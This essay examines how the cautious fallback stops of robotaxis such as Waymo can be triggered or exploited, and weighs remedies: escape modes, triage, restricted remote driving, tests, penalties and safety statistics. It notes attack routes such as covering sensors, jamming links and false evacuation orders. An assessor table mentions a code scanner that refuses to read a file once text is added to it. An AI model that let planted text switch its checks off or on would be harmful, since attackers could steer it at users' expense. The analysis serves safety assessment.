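Companies also have a legal reason not to write such numbers down. Brettin and colleagues point out that after an accident, a court will ask whether a less risky alternative was available. An internal document that weighs a passenger's delay against a pedestrian's injury would be awkward evidence for the company.

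But a design implies a ratio even if nobody has written one down. If a car stops only when the chance of a hazard is at least 1%, its design treats failing to stop for a real hazard as 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly. It seems better to state the ratio and let people argue about it. Engineers can then try a range of values. If the decision is the same throughout the range, as it is for a man in front of the car, the exact numbers don't matter. If the decision changes, the designers should not choose the ratio alone.

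### Better places to stop

Stopping on a quiet shoulder is less dangerous than stopping in a fast lane, so designers could rank the possible stopping places and have the car aim for the best one it can reach. Kröger and Brettin report that Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argued for such a hierarchy in a 2021 paper. Kröger and Brettin themselves consider the shoulder usually the least risky place to stop on a highway. They also consider a stop in a city street lane less dangerous than one in a highway lane, because the surrounding traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped cars. They base these comparisons on reasoning and give no measurements of the risks.

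An agent needs spare sensors, power and computers to reach a better place after a failure. Kröger and Brettin add that the spares should differ from the originals, since identical parts can fail for the same reason. Nuclear engineers learned this with emergency power systems, for which they recommend diesel generators of different designs.

If cars drive to a better place before stopping, damaged vehicles move more, which is how the Cruise crash of 2023 became much worse. An attacker can also wait at a predictable stopping place. Shoulders fill up quickly, since a hundred cars parked end to end need about 600 meters. And a rider whose car someone is blocking gets no help, because the car can't reach the better place.

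### Driving on with reduced ability

Some stops are avoidable because the vehicle can still do part of its job. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and others in which a car that loses some of its sensing range would keep driving within a restricted part of its operational design domain (ODD).

A car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 meters per second squared, its speed *v* in meters per second must satisfy

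0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ sensing range in meters

With a range of 100 meters, the car can travel at up to about 95 km/h. With 40 meters, the limit is about 58 km/h, so the car would have to leave the freeway, but it could probably take its passengers home on city streets.

The main drawback is testing. Ten components that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, and engineers would have to decide which combinations are safe to drive with. A second failure is also more dangerous in a car that has already lost its backup.

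An attacker who covers one sensor would gain less if the car slowed down instead of stopping. But if the software overestimated what the remaining sensors could detect, the attack would leave the car driving among pedestrians it might miss. Waymo's rule of stopping after sensor tampering avoids this danger but leaves the rider in a stopped car.

### Letting a threatened rider get away

An escape mode would let a car leave when someone threatens the people inside. The rider could press a button, and a remote assistant could confirm the danger through the cameras. The car would then look for a path with nobody in it, forward or in reverse, and take it at walking pace. At 1 meter per second, a car that reacts in a fifth of a second can stop within about 35 centimeters. The low speed reduces *H* as well as *p*.

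There seems to be no public test of such a mode in a robotaxi, though parts of it exist, since Waymo's specialist staff may already move cars a very short distance at very low speed. The mode might have helped Doug Fulop in January 2026, when his attacker was punching the windows, depending on where the man was standing. It would have helped Sherman Watson less in May, because one of the two attackers grabbed the car's bumper. Two people can defeat the mode completely by standing at opposite ends of a car in a narrow street.

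Brettin and colleagues allow for something similar in remote driving. They would normally rule out remote driving where the car could not stop itself safely, but suggest it might be acceptable when someone inside or outside the car is in imminent danger. They list this among the cases that need further evaluation.

Some people would misuse the button. A rider in a hurry could press it to get through a protest or a busy crosswalk, and a robber could use it to leave the scene. Having a human confirm each request would prevent much of this, but the rider would then depend on that human answering quickly.

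Full manual control is a worse idea for most riders, who may be drunk, blind or 15 years old. Kröger and Brettin give high priority to preventing accidental or malicious contact with the controls from switching off automated driving. It is safer to give riders smaller powers, such as a horn that always works or a button that sends the car to the nearest staffed police or fire station. Both would have little downside, and the button could have helped Stephanie when a car full of men followed her home.

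### More helpers and a better queue

A larger remote staff shortens stops that end when a human replies. In the earlier example, 15 assistants could answer 30 requests a minute, so a surge to 60 a minute would take 30 assistants. On an ordinary day, with 20 requests a minute, 20 of those 30 would be idle. Kröger and Brettin also warn that people who suddenly go from too little work to too much are likely to make more mistakes. Standby staff may therefore be less effective in an emergency than one would expect from their number.

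Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, is much cheaper. Suppose 300 cars are waiting, and ten of them are blocking an ambulance or carrying a rider who is under attack. If staff take requests in order of arrival, some of those ten may wait ten minutes. If the ten go first, the 15 assistants can reach all of them within about half a minute, and everyone else waits roughly 20 seconds longer. People could abuse triage by falsely reporting danger, although staff who can see the camera feeds could dismiss many of those reports quickly.

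For mass events, it may be better to keep cars away than to rescue them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that autonomous vehicles may not enter. Vehicles already inside must leave, and the state can restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars violate a zone. The rules also set new standards for remote operations staff.

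Officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car moving at 30 km/h covers a kilometer in that time, but one in a traffic jam like San Francisco's on July 4 may not move at all, so the orders work best when officials issue them early. Attackers could also exploit these orders, because anyone able to send a convincing false one could clear a district of robotaxis.

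### Remote driving, but only where the car can stop alone

A remote driver could steer a stuck car around an obstacle that its software refuses to pass, but the connection may fail. Brettin and colleagues would therefore permit remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) by itself.

The usual alternative is to restrict remote driving to areas with a good network. One objection is that no manufacturer can guarantee a connection, because it depends on other companies' towers and on how many people are using them. If the car can stop safely without the connection, a lost signal is no longer a safety failure, and the manufacturer has to prove the reliability only of equipment it controls.

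Another proposal, attributed to several earlier groups, is to keep a corridor clear ahead of the car so that it has room to brake if the signal drops. At 30 km/h, with half a second to notice the loss and braking at 4 meters per second squared, the corridor has to be about 13 meters long. It doesn't protect against a car following too closely, and anyone who steps into it can stop the vehicle.

Brettin and colleagues prefer a separate onboard system whose only function is to bring the car to an acceptable stop. It may be easier to build than software that can drive through a construction site, because it has to do much less. But it still has to interpret the site well enough to stop there, and some places will be too difficult for it. The rule therefore forbids remote driving in some of the places where cars most need it. It also conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the MRM as a function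 of the automated driving system (ADS) rather than of a dedicated system.

The proposal is a design concept with a worked example, so its effect on real traffic is unknown. Someone could still jam the connection to force a stop, but the car would make a planned stop instead of continuing to move with nobody controlling it.

### Tests for needless stops

A company can search its driving software for unjustified stops before release, as PlanFuzz did with simulated boxes and bicycles. Fixing them leaves fewer triggers without making the car less careful about real hazards, if the testers judge correctly which stops are unjustified.

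Testers should score missed hazards as well as needless stops. Suppose two cars each meet 1,000 cues, of which 100 are real. Car A stops for 5% of the false cues but never misses a real one. Car B stops for only 1% of the false cues but misses one real hazard in a thousand.

| | Needless stops | Missed hazards | Total cost if *S* = 1 and *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Car B | 9 | 0.1 | 109 |

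Passengers would probably prefer Car B, since it gets stuck a fifth as often. But it also does more harm, and a tester would need thousands of real hazards to notice. This makes it hard to improve a cautious design, even though it is easy to criticize one. Publishing the results would put useful pressure on companies, but attackers could also use a detailed list of unfixed flaws.

### Penalties for blocking a vehicle

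Fines could reduce how often people deliberately trigger a fallback. The penalty should come from the law, because a car that threatened or delayed people would endanger bystanders. Its effect depends on the chance of being caught. If one offender in a hundred is fined $500, the average cost per offender is $5, about as much as the no-show charge that failed to discourage 50 people from summoning Waymos to a dead-end street.

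The cars' cameras record most incidents, so attackers could be caught more often. Much of the difficulty is deciding who may use the footage, as it was after the attack on Watson. If a company committed to preserving footage and releasing it after an attack on a rider, attackers would face a greater risk of being caught, even without a new criminal offense.

A broad law against obstructing autonomous vehicles would be harder to justify. It could apply to people who are crossing legally or who have collapsed in the road, and it would give companies a way to report protesters. It would also do little to stop someone who is drunk or enraged.

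Regulators can penalize the companies too. California Insider reports that California now allows police to cite autonomous vehicles. Charging a company for the time firefighters spend moving its cars would make the company bear more of the cost when they stop. But charging for every stop would reward companies whose cars keep going when they should stop.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it improves | Help for a rider whose car someone is blocking | New opening for abuse |
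|---|---|---|---|
| Better stopping places | Each stop is less dangerous | None | Attackers wait where cars pull over |
| Driving on with reduced ability | Fewer stops | Little | Attackers make a car drive half-blind |
| Escape mode | Riders can leave | Some, if there is a clear path | Riders push through crowds |
| More staff and triage | Stops end sooner | Some | False reports of danger |
| Restricted remote driving | Lost connections are less dangerous | Little | Jamming still forces a stop |
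| Tests for needless stops | Fewer triggers work | None | Published flaws guide attackers |
| Penalties | Fewer people try | Some, if they fear being caught | Companies report protesters |

Triage, tests and access to footage look like the best places to start, because they cost fairly little and don't require a car to take more risks near people. An escape mode is riskier and less proven, but it is the only remedy here that could get a car away from an attacker before anyone else arrives.

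### The case for leaving caution alone

Waymo's safety record is a good reason to be careful with these changes. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, also examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The 68% figure varied by city, from 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

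Attacks on riders look rare beside these figures. California has had one reported attack for every 4 million trips, or roughly one for every 32 million miles at about 8 miles per trip. Over that distance, Waymo's figures imply about 100 fewer injury crashes. If the press hears of only one attack in a hundred, there are about as many attacks as avoided injury crashes, though most of the unreported attacks are presumably mild. A change that made the cars even slightly worse at avoiding crashes could easily do more harm than the attacks it prevented.

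The comparison has limits. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) matched the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and locations, and Waymo still uses this approach. The company acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. Its human figures include an estimate for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and they can't be adjusted for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the software and cars keep changing, so data from old miles may reveal little about today's system. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also quotes him as saying that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than humans to expand.

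The 82% also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping readily. A robotaxi is never drunk or asleep, and it can look in every direction at once. If most of the benefit comes from those advantages, engineers could remove some needless stops without losing much of it.

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash offers a weak clue. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, the smallest reduction of any type. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. Needless braking could contribute to this, but so could the fact that even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light. The figures don't separate these two causes or show which vehicle hit the other.

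### Too little caution in construction zones

In 2026, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake on freeways, repeatedly driving into construction zones. In May, the company paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars responded to these zones. In June, it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 such cases, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs that closed the ramp.

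Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July. Sataua reports that on November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

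The 82% figure can't be used to judge whether the ban was justified, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence, because even if one entry in a hundred would injure a worker, there would still be about an 85% chance of no injuries in 16 entries.

These events show why engineers can't just make cars less cautious around traffic cones. Another Waymo sat for more than ten minutes at cones that were not in its way. A rule that let cars pass cones more readily might have freed that car, but it might also send others into work zones. Nothing in the reports suggests that such a change caused the freeway incidents.

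Better perception helps more here than with a man blocking a taxi, because an open lane and a closed one differ in ways a car could detect. It also matters more, because on a freeway both driving into a work zone at speed and stopping in a live lane for no reason can kill someone.

### Questions for an assessor

A regulator or buyer could assess how exploitable a cautious response is by asking its designers five questions. The answers below are for three of the cases covered earlier.

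| Question | Robotaxi that waits for a person | Drone that lands when it loses GPS | Code scanner that refuses to read a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Anyone on the street | Anyone nearby with a jammer | Anyone who can add text to the file |
| What does it cost them? | Their time, and some risk of arrest | The equipment, and some risk of arrest | Almost nothing |
| Who pays? | Riders and other traffic | The owner, and anyone underneath | Analysts, or people who install malware |
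| How does it end? | The person leaves or help arrives | Someone collects the drone | Another check gives an answer |
| What if a thousand do it together? | Streets block and the help queue grows | Drones come down all over a city | Updates stall, or malware spreads |

An assessor should ask for evidence with each answer. To test how easily a stop can be triggered, outsiders might try to cause one with $100 and no inside knowledge. The longest stops are more informative than the average about how stops end, because a fleet whose stops average two minutes can still leave someone on an elevated road for two hours. The designers should also say what happens if the expected help never comes.

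To answer the last question, a company could run a drill that simulates a thousand cars asking for help during a blackout, with half its assistants offline and the emergency hotline busy. The drill would be much less disruptive than finding out during a real blackout, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.
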